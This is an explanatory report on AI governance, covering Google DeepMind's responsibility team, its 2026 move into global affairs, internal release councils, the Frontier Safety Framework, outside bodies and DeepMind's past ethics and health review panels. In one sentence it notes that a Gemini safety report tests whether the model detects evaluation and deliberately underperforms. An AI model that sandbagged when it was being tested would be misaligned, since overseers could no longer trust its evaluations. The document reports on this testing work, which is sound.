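# Corporate responsibility roles at frontier AI developers and the independence of AI governance bodies

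## Company responsibility teams and the outside bodies they deal with

In August 2025 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit community of companies, academic institutions and civil society groups, appointed Helen King to its board of directors. King is vice president of responsibility at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's most advanced AI models. She now helps direct an organisation concerned with how the AI industry should behave while holding a senior post in that industry. People disagree about whether such arrangements inform an outside body or compromise it.

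King's employer is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are two others. Lawmakers have wanted something easier to measure than capability, and California's statute uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, 2025). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 stayed under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A company with one model above the threshold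 is still a frontier developer under the statute, but it doesn't have to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold. Capability is a better guide than computing power for judging whose interests an outside body has to reckon with.

### Responsibility work and its neighbours

A responsibility team is a group of employees who assess the risks and social effects of their company's AI and advise on or review its release. Some companies call it an "ethics" or "responsible AI" team. Google DeepMind's team had roughly 90 people in August 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*,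 which cites Wall Street Journal reporting.

Much of the work is committee work. In the job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager*, Google DeepMind sought someone to anticipate risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks), work with research, product and policy teams, and run the AGI Safety Council, an internal group on extreme risks. King co-chairs a second internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, with the laboratory's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, this council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's statement of what its AI should and should not do.

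Technical safety research is a different occupation from responsibility work. Technical researchers develop methods for building or understanding AI systems. One example, from Google DeepMind (2025), is Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval, a training technique that aims to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people. Researchers study whether such a technique works, while responsibility employees assess a particular model, including its flaws, and advise on who should get it and under what restrictions. Some jobs involve both kinds of work, since testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes technical skill.

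Legal compliance starts from rules already in force, whereas a responsibility team also looks at harms that no law addresses. But an assessment that responsibility staff once carried out voluntarily can become a legal duty. California now requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so an assessment can become binding once the company puts it in the framework. Under the text that AGORA archives, a materially false statement about that compliance is itself a violation. Google previously housed the two functions together, with its Responsible Innovation team inside the office of compliance and integrity, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

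The difference between responsibility and public policy roles matters most for outside bodies. Policy staff deal with governments and advance the company's position. Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026), another job advertisement, required ten years in public policy, government affairs or executive engagement, and preferred candidates with a record of "analyzing, drafting, or influencing policies". A responsibility assessment is written mainly for readers inside the company, and it is of little use unless it can conclude against what the company wants to do. Colleagues on an outside board may therefore expect advocacy from a policy executive and expert judgement from a responsibility executive.

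The Partnership on AI's board has included company staff from both responsibility and policy roles. When King joined, it also appointed Roslyn Docktor, a vice president who drives IBM's public policy agenda. Some people have done both kinds of work. Verity Harding was DeepMind's global head of public policy, and according to Stanford HAI's biography, *Verity Harding*, she also co-founded DeepMind's ethics research unit and the Partnership on AI, and served on the network of experts that developed AI principles for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Google brought the two functions closer in 2026 when it moved King's team into global affairs, the division that handles its lobbying.

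### Six kinds of outside body

None of the bodies described below can order a frontier developer to do anything. They differ in what they produce and in how it can later become binding.

The Partnership on AI is a multi-stakeholder body, an organisation in which companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments take part. Such nonprofits publish guidance and bring together people who would otherwise meet as opponents. A member company can decline to follow a recommendation, and the organisation's influence over it comes mostly from the company's concern for its reputation.

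UN expert panels assess evidence for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the current example, has 40 members and first met in March 2026. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* presents it as a possible shared basis of evidence for policymaking, provided that it can balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy. Its reports bind no state or company, but Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, treats its preliminary report as a reference point for AI governance worldwide and therefore objects to its definition of AI. He argues that the definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies that borrow it will leave them out too. This objection is debatable, because the same report names design and deployment decisions as the primary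 drivers of harm, in a passage Salvaggio himself quotes. His account of how wording is reused across documents is harder to dismiss. The panel's definition reworks language from the OECD, whose AI principles are voluntary, and from the European Union's AI Act, which is law, so similar wording can be part of a legal obligation in one document and only advice in another.

High-level commissions are groups of prominent people, including executives and former officials, whom a government or an international organisation asks for recommendations. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI was such a commission, although it was not called one. Its recommendations were not binding, but the UN General Assembly later created an international scientific panel on AI, as the body's 2024 report had proposed.

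Standards committees write technical specifications. The C2PA coalition, for example, maintains Content Credentials, a standard for recording where an image or video came from and how it was made. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions "substantial contributions" to version 2.1, and Google has built the standard into the Pixel 10's camera. Such standards are voluntary until a law, a contract or a large customer requires them. Industry associations, by contrast, admit only companies and exist to develop common positions and practices. Google DeepMind says it co-founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, which was formed in 2023.

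Under California's statute, the work of both kinds of body can become legally binding. A large developer's published framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (text at AGORA). The statute does not require any particular standard, but the company must follow whatever it writes into its framework or face civil penalties. People who sit on a standards committee or settle what the industry's consensus is may therefore be drafting part of a future legal obligation for their own employers, which gives them reason to make it workable but also undemanding.

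Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit research group METR, test models or examine a company's claims about them. Google obtained assessments of Gemini 3 from outside evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. An evaluator can publish an unfavourable finding if the terms of its access allow, but it cannot stop a release. At Google DeepMind, an internal forum called Launch Review decides whether to release a model. The California statute requires large developers to disclose a summary of how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model.

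### Five forms of corporate presence

Holding a seat is the most visible way for a company to be present in an outside body, but there are other ways, some of which don't appear on a membership list.

- **Director.** An employee sits on the governing board, as King does, and shares in decisions about strategy, money and senior appointments. A director normally owes loyalty to the organisation she directs, whoever employs her elsewhere.
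- **Expert in a personal capacity.** An employee serves as an individual expert and not as the delegate of an employer. UN bodies commonly appoint members on this footing. The company has no right to instruct the expert, but it still pays the salary.
- **Delegate.** An employee speaks for the company and may take instructions from it. This is the usual arrangement in an industry association, and everyone in the room knows whose position they are hearing.
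- **Funder.** A company pays fees or grants without necessarily sending anyone.
- **Supplier of evidence.** A company provides the data, model access or answers on which the body's conclusions rest.

A governance body can be linked to AI companies indirectly, through the companies' funders. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Checking the panel for company employees would not have found the reported connection.

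An outside evaluator can depend on a company for evidence, and this is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary cooperation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. It lists what Anthropic gave METR, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as internal test suites and internal monitoring. METR tried to mark each place where such material had informed its own conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions rely on it, though they cannot check the material themselves.

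One company may be involved in several of these ways at once. Google provides the UK AI Security Institute with access to proprietary models under a memorandum of understanding, and the two also collaborate on research and issue joint reports. The institute is both an outside examiner of Google's models and, on some projects, Google's co-author. This is reasonable, since few others have such models to study, but the institute could lose access and research opportunities if its relationship with Google deteriorates.

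### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's other duties or gains could bias their judgement, whether or not they do. Suppose a member of a town's planning committee owns a field, and the committee has to decide on a new road that would double the field's value. She has a conflict of interest as soon as the road appears on the agenda, however she votes and whatever her reasons. Pointing this out does not accuse her of anything. The usual remedies don't require anyone to establish her motives either. She declares that she owns the field, and she may recuse herself, which means stepping out of the discussion or the decision.

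Showing that someone has a conflict of interest requires only a list of their duties and what they stand to gain. Showing bias requires knowing how they judged and how they would have judged without the conflict, which is seldom possible from outside. Whether someone has a conflict also depends on the decision. An employee of a frontier developer who sits on a nonprofit's board has one when the board considers guidance on a practice her employer follows, but probably has none when it chooses an office lease. People outside companies can have conflicts too. An academic whose laboratory depends on a donor's grants has one when the donor's investments come up for assessment.

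### Why have companies there at all

One argument for corporate participation is that companies know more about their systems than outsiders do. They test their most capable systems for some time before anyone outside sees them, and Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside the laboratories. An outside body with no contact there will tend to write about older models. The other argument is that companies can carry out recommendations. King can take an outside board's proposal to the internal council she co-chairs, whereas a critic with no such position can only publish recommendations. Sharing knowledge does not require a seat or a vote, since a company can do it by answering questions. Anthropic also says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with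 access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which would share knowledge without putting an employee on anyone's board. The second argument supports a seat more strongly, because people who helped shape a recommendation are more likely to defend it at work.

If an outside body depends on companies for knowledge, those companies choose much of what it learns. Its members also have a reason to recommend what companies will accept if their recommendations matter only when companies adopt them. This can happen without threats or dishonest votes. People may drop a proposal before drafting it because one large company would plainly refuse it, and they may regard that as realism. A company can also cite its place in a respected body as a sign of good conduct, whether or not the body has changed anything the company does. Embedding evaluators removes the company's vote but leaves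 some of the dependence, because a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

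## What responsibility staff can decide, and whom they answer to

People who help shape an outside body's recommendation may defend it when they return to work, but their colleagues don't have to listen. How much an executive can help such a body influence her company depends on what her office can decide and who can overrule it. Google DeepMind has published a fair amount about how its responsibility staff advise and review, but much less about whether they can stop a release.

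### Advising, reviewing, blocking and publishing

A responsibility team may have any of four powers. If it can only advise, product managers are free to ignore its opinion, and nobody has to tell it about a project in time to comment. If it has the power to review, every project must come before it at a set point and it records any objections, but someone else may still decide to go ahead. A team with the power to approve releases can delay or block them. A team with the power to publish can tell outsiders what it found without permission from the managers whose product it examined.

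Suppose testers find that a new model gives real help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. If they are advisers, they can only recommend stronger filters. If they are reviewers, they can make sure the release manager has their finding before launch. If they can block a release, they can hold the model until the filters work. If they can publish, the manager knows that ignoring them might be reported in the press, so a right to publish can partly substitute for a veto.

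Google's managers have used their control over publication against the company's ethics staff. In late 2020 they told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She objected and lost her job, in what Google called a resignation and she called a dismissal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers, including a six-month embargo on some generative AI work. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to hold papers back, and outsiders cannot tell whether a withheld paper would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company.

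Several people have usually handled a finding by the time it is published. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a concern about a model's abilities moves through thresholds, tests, safeguard design, internal review and "selective disclosure" before it reaches a public safety document. Managers can narrow or drop the concern at any of these stages. Someone who reads only the published document will have trouble telling whether the company resolved a concern or left it out.

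### Councils and forums inside Google DeepMind

Four internal bodies have a part in these decisions, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it considers | Its power, as Google describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Helen King and Lila Ibrahim, co-chairs | Research, projects and collaborations | Evaluates and advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Extreme risks from future AGI | Analyses and recommends |
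| Launch Review | Not given in Google's description | Releases of models | Approves |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Recommends to the board and management |

The Responsibility and Safety Council has the broadest remit. Besides evaluating work, it advises and partners with research and product teams on what Google DeepMind calls its "highest impact work". A reviewer who joins a project early can fix problems while they are still easy to fix, but may later find it awkward to reject a project she helped design.

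The council measures projects against Google's AI Principles, but the management whose projects it reviews writes those principles and can change them, which weakens the council's authority. In February 2025, Google removed from the principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology. A military project that conflicted with the principles in 2024 might therefore pass a year later, even with the same reviewers and the same facts.

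Legg's AGI Safety Council deals with dangers that today's products may not yet pose. It analyses risks and good practice and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind, and it works closely with the council that King co-chairs. Responsibility staff have helped to run it. Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI safety manager in its Responsible Development and Innovation team who would manage the council's operation. If Google included that team in the 2026 transfer, the people who organise the council's work now answer to global affairs, while the council's chair is a scientist at the laboratory.

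Of the four bodies, only Launch Review makes decisions. Google describes it as the forum that approves model releases, so it can presumably also refuse them. Products built on a model go through separate reviews. Google's description of the forum doesn't include its members or voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether King or anyone from her team has a vote, or whether one objector could hold up a launch. The AGI Futures Council has the most powerful members of the four, including directors of Google's parent company, but it makes recommendations about long-term direction and does not rule on particular models.

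### How Google decides that a risk is acceptable

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's rules for the most serious risks. The current version, 3.1, dates from April. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are abilities that could let a model contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

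Before a new frontier model first goes to outside users, staff test how close it comes to each level. If it crosses an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level as a warning, staff analyse the danger and draw up a response plan. Most plans tighten security around the model or limit what it will do for users. Staff then assess the remaining risk. For a model that has reached a critical level, they also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular release is safe enough. The company then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

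Several of these steps leave room for argument, and a responsibility employee who wanted to stop a release could lose at any of them. If staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is far from a critical level, their response plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. For misuse, Google DeepMind also lets decision-makers consider what other companies have already released. If similarly capable models are available with few safeguards, one more probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it weakens a reviewer's case as competitors release models with fewer safeguards. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants precautions to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

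Google does not name the person or committee that makes one of the more delicate decisions, which is whether a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, can skip the full assessment. It says only that "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the new version as a real improvement, chiefly because of its earlier thresholds and stronger security, but criticises its governance section as thin. In that section, Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

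This gap has legal consequences in California, where a large developer must comply with its own published framework. Google has never named anyone who is entitled to block a release, so a regulator could hardly accuse it of overruling that person.

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, only models that have reached a critical level need a safety case, and Google treats a model that has reached no threshold as acceptable for release. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a stricter rule. It states that no model can go into broad use until a designated internal body approves a safety case.

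In late September 2026, Google announced that it would restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, and keep it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Someone at Google was therefore able to put safety ahead of a full launch, but only internal records would show whether responsibility staff forced the decision, supported it or heard about it afterwards.

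### Where Google has placed its responsibility teams

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its budget, promotions and priorities. It can affect a review even if no manager asks for a different conclusion. A tester may soften a finding because the person who decides her promotion also has to ship the model on time. A manager can also end an inquiry by reassigning the people working on it. Google has changed the reporting lines of its responsibility staff at least three times since the start of 2024.

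Until January 2024, Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics was a small group called Responsible Innovation, which reviewed internal projects for compatibility with the company's AI Principles. The group belonged to the compliance office within global affairs, according to the news report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. That month the group lost its leader, and Google began to restructure it. Four people familiar with the changes described them to a reporter in the same month that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for 2024. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

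In April 2024 Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to where the company builds its models. Other responsibility staff went to Google's central trust and safety team.

The 2026 move took staff in the opposite direction, during a turbulent month at the laboratory. On August 5, Google published Pichai's message to DeepMind's teams about a set of changes, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of DeepMind, and Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had meanwhile been trying to motivate staff,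 as he did after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. These events don't establish why Google moved the responsibility team, but they do suggest that the people whose work the team reviewed were under pressure to deliver faster.

Later in August, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's responsibility team would move to global affairs. She had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The move took effect in early September as part of a broader integration of DeepMind into the rest of Google. It affected the team's hands-on testing of models and its committee work.

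Members of the team told their managers that the change would weaken their independence and their ability to detect threats. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work and worried that they would no longer know which research questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" and that this would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of models and products.

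Almost all public information about the objections comes from the Journal's reporting, which the other outlets repeat. The Journal reported what staff feared before the move, but nobody has published a comparable account of what they have experienced since.

### Two readings of the 2026 move

Reviewers can be freer when they work apart from the people who build models. While the team was in DeepMind, an employee who wanted to delay Gemini ultimately answered to the executive whose laboratory had to deliver it, whereas global affairs has no model to deliver. Banks keep their risk officers outside the trading desks' chain of command for much the same reason, since a trader's manager shares in the gains from a risky position and may be slow to see its danger.

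Google's arrangement differs from a bank's in two ways, however. A bank's chief risk officer normally has a right to see the traders' positions and a direct route to the board. She also doesn't work for the department that presents the bank to legislators. Part of the job of global affairs is to persuade governments that they can trust Google with powerful AI. If a study found that long conversations with a chatbot make some users more isolated, an engineer would see a problem to fix in the next version, while a lobbyist would also see something that a hostile senator could read aloud at a hearing. Rather than suppress the study, the lobbyist's manager could ask for more research, a narrower question or more cautious wording, and each request might be defensible on its own.

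Staff may also lose access that an organisation chart doesn't show. Google could guarantee testers a copy of every model without telling them what is coming. Reviewers learn much of what they need to know informally, for example that a team is training a model to use a new tool, or that nobody is looking into an odd result in an early version. A tester who hears about the tool a few months early can design a test for it instead of improvising one when the model is finished. The refused transfer requests fit this concern, since the employees who made them wanted to stay near the researchers, but Google may have refused for an ordinary reason, such as needing the team's specialists to stay with the team.

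Google argues that the transfer would improve coordination. Its many responsibility and safety teams review models and the products built on them through different channels. A risk that a tester finds in a model may reappear in a search feature or an assistant for teenagers, and it is easier to track if the same managers oversee both reviews. That would be a benefit, but it is separate from independence, and Google did not argue in its statement that the staff would be freer under global affairs.

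The worry about access and the new superiors seems better founded than the hope of greater freedom. Distance gives reviewers more freedom only if their superiors have little at stake in the result, and global affairs has a large stake in how Google looks. An office that answered directly to Alphabet's directors would have the same distance with less conflict of interest. Still, Google ran reviews under its AI Principles from inside global affairs before 2024, so the location alone does not prevent reviews.

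Google's publications since the transfer are mildly reassuring. The Argon announcement came about a month after the transfer. In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has long sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and on harmful manipulation, two subjects close to the transferred team's work. Both sections, and the one on cybersecurity, cover independent external testing. The report also covers whether the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

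However, staff may have done much of the testing behind the report before they changed managers. Better evidence would be a comparison of the testers' access to unfinished models before and after September, and a count of the studies they proposed and the ones Google allowed them to publish. Whatever that evidence shows, the transfer means that King's colleagues on the board of the Partnership on AI now serve with a responsibility executive who leads a team in the same division as Google's lobbyists.

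### What researchers have learned from responsibility staff

Others complained before Google's employees did that reorganisation gets in the way of their work. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020), by Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury, draws on interviews with 26 practitioners in 19 organisations about what helped or hindered them. Many described companies that acted on ethical problems when the press, customers or regulators pushed them to, and that left it unclear who was accountable. People often did the work in addition to their official jobs, and their employers' performance measures took little account of it. The Partnership on AI, which has corporate members, employed one of the four researchers and so helped to document how little authority people who do this work may have.

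Three years later Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, an interview study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found three obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, which left little time for ethical questions. Managers rewarded measurable progress, and ethical improvement is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships through which ethics staff learned what other teams were doing. Workers who raised objections anyway took a personal risk, which weighed most on people from marginalised backgrounds.

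The finding about reorganisations is relevant to Google, where staff predicted in 2026 that they would no longer see how Gemini was being developed. It also suggests that repeatedly changing the reporting line may do harm whatever the new line is, because staff have to rebuild their contacts each time. A team that moved closer to the developers in 2024 and away from them in 2026 could have had to do this twice.

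Both interview studies may overrepresent staff who feel powerless, since they may be more willing to talk to a researcher than staff who are content. Both also predate the published safety frameworks that frontier developers now rely on. Those frameworks have given some staff a formal role in release decisions, which many of the interviewees lacked. But the frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so an employee who worries about loneliness or discrimination may have little more say than before.

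### Arrangements at other developers

Other large developers have tried most of the possible places for this work. Microsoft created its Office of Responsible AI in 2019 within its legal and corporate affairs department, which also deals with governments, so Google's choice in 2026 has a precedent at a close competitor. Microsoft also had a group called Ethics and Society, which worked with designers and engineers on particular products, but it laid off the group's last members in 2023. Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products, where they were close to the people building them but no longer a separate group.

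OpenAI and Anthropic have been more specific than Google about who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. They may reject the recommendation, but outsiders know whom to blame if that happens. OpenAI's board also has a safety committee with the stated authority to delay a release.

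The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan took that post while serving as chief science officer. An officer in that position has the knowledge and access that Google's staff feared losing. But he also helps lead the research whose results he must judge, a conflict that separating the role from the people who build the models would remove.

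Anthropic has gone further than Google in inviting outsiders to check its judgement. GovAI's review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic has committed to seeking external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google provides for involving outside parties "as needed", but does not specify when that would be or what they would see. These differences matter more than job titles, because someone at Anthropic can point to a written procedure when a manager wants to go ahead without a review. Google's staff have a procedure for the technical assessment, but much less in writing about who decides when people disagree over its result.

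### What insiders have managed to change

Staff with no veto can still change what their company does. Google's researchers, for example, studied how generative AI can manipulate people. Google says it then turned that work into a new critical level in its safety framework, covering models that could systematically change what users believe or do in ways that cause severe harm. By October 2026, Google had to test every new frontier model for harmful manipulation, and the subject took up more than a dozen pages of its report on Argon. Nobody had to defy a manager to bring this about, and the test didn't require Google to give up a customer.

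Employees who opposed military contracts in 2026 had a very different experience. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former researcher's campaign, which began in January after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had shot and killed at least two people. He learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department and urged it to stop. He soon also tried to keep Google from signing a Pentagon agreement that had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wanted the company's ethical commitments "to hold under pressure". Google signed a Pentagon deal anyway, and he writes that he cannot claim to have won.

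Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the agreement, and that DeepMind workers voted in May to unionise, aiming to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. In June a Google director resigned over the defence contracts. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that the director had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". Even senior staff, then, had little influence once the company's leaders had made up their minds about a major customer.

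Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018, when thousands of them objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and wrote the AI Principles, including the pledge on weapons that it removed seven years later. By 2026 Google also faced more competition for such work. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts, Fortune reported, and only Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. Google's leaders could see that they might face similar penalties if they sided with their staff.

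## What independence consists of, tested on oversight bodies that companies created

Managers can overrule employees who object to a company's plans, which is one reason to want oversight from people the company doesn't employ. DeepMind and Google have promised or set up several bodies for this purpose since 2014, and their histories are useful evidence of what independence requires. A body is independent if it can choose its subjects, weigh evidence and publish conclusions, and no interested party can stop it or punish it for doing so. Six narrower questions make that definition easier to apply.

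### Six questions about a body

1. Who pays? A funder who can cut next year's budget has some influence even if nobody mentions it.
2. Who appoints and removes the members? A company that makes the appointments can pick people it expects to be agreeable, and can decline to renew those who turn out not to be.
3. Who chooses the subjects? If members only answer questions that the company sends them, they will miss whatever it would rather not ask.
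4. Who controls the evidence? Members may be free to investigate anything and still need the company's documents, test results or models.
5. Who can stop publication? Delaying a report or insisting on cuts counts here, as well as forbidding it.
6. Who can close the body?

A body can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, so an overall label such as "fairly independent" would hide its strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a newspaper employs a readers' editor to investigate complaints about its own reporters. The owner chose her and pays her salary, but she decides which complaints to take up, reads the reporters' notes and prints her findings unedited. Readers have good reason to believe her when she faults a front-page story, but much less reason to assume that her column will exist next year, since the owner can quickly abolish her post.

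The answers also depend on whose interference one is worried about, so anyone who calls a body independent should say whom it is independent of. Google cannot dismiss the staff of the UK AI Security Institute or cut its budget, but British ministers can. Companies can cut the budget of an association that depends on their fees, but ministers cannot. A company may want a finding softened because it has a product to sell, while a government may want the same because it is courting an investor or using the system in its own army. The UN's scientific panel has to stay independent of both companies and governments.

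### The ethics board of 2014

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the laboratory's technology. The companies did not announce the board. The public learned of it from a leak, reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) on the day of the acquisition. The promise seems to have mattered to DeepMind's founders. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who had not seen the details of the negotiations, told The Guardian in January 2017 that, to his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board.

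Three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not name the board's members, describe its discussions or confirm that it had officially met. In January 2016, Demis Hassabis told the newspaper that it was "an internal board" whose purpose so far was mainly to educate its members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board concerned with long-term issues should care more about doing the work well than about doing it quickly. That is a good reason to take years over a first decision, but a weaker one for withholding names, since members can deliberate in private even if the public knows who they are. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, was already running a six-person ethics board openly.

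In 2019, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the acquisition. He wrote that it would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the laboratory ever created it. His source for this was one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Another unnamed source told him that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

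If both sources were right, the board had more power on paper than any outside panel that DeepMind or Google set up later, and that power was meant to check Google. The board was much less suited to checking DeepMind, because the founders would have been judging their own laboratory. Outsiders cannot verify this because neither company has published the contract or the list of members.

### The DeepMind Health panel

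DeepMind was much more open about the panel that reviewed its health division. The division opened in February 2016 and worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams needed patient records, and many people were uneasy about a Google subsidiary handling them. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led the division, recruited nine unpaid reviewers, including Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. They first met in June 2016 and elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as their chair.

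Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished, according to the panel's first annual report (2017). They set their own agenda, and DeepMind required only an annual report. The company gave them a budget of £50,000, which they could spend on outside experts without its approval, and it agreed to an increase when they spent £59,315. Suleyman, who wrote that DeepMind needed people who would "yell at us", had chosen every member himself, though none had worked with him before.

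The panel therefore chose what to examine and what to publish, which is unusual for a body that a company creates. It had generous access to evidence, but that access depended on DeepMind's goodwill. The members acknowledged that DeepMind would not have given them this access without trusting them "to behave responsibly".

Their work had some effect. A security review they commissioned found minor vulnerabilities, and a year later they were satisfied that DeepMind had dealt with them. They also recommended that the company publish its future public-sector contracts, and DeepMind put its agreements with two more hospital trusts on its website.

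Outsiders disagreed about the first report. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's access, budget and freedom to speak, in comments that the Science Media Centre collected. medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, complained that the report answered "none of the obvious questions" about DeepMind's arrangement with the Royal Free hospital trust in London. Britain's data protection regulator had just found that the arrangement broke the law. Shah was judging the panel's terms and medConfidential its findings, so both may have been right. Reviewers who are free to ask hard questions may still not ask them, particularly if the company under review chose the reviewers.

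Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had gone unpaid as a mark of independence, but the workload favoured people whose employers would donate their time. They considered asking a foundation to pay them, but expected people to wonder why a third party would want to save DeepMind money. They settled on a fee of £6,157 a year from DeepMind (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). The fee created a small financial tie to the company but made it easier for people without a generous employer to serve.

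The panel and DeepMind also agreed on more formal rules in 2018. The chair and a company representative would nominate new reviewers together, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The panel would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything it published outside the annual report. The company could respond but not veto publication, and newspapers commonly offer the people they write about a similar chance. The company's control over appointments was the greater weakness, because reviewers initially served for only one year.

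According to Hodson's sources, panel member Mike Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the panel had provided more radical governance than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly.

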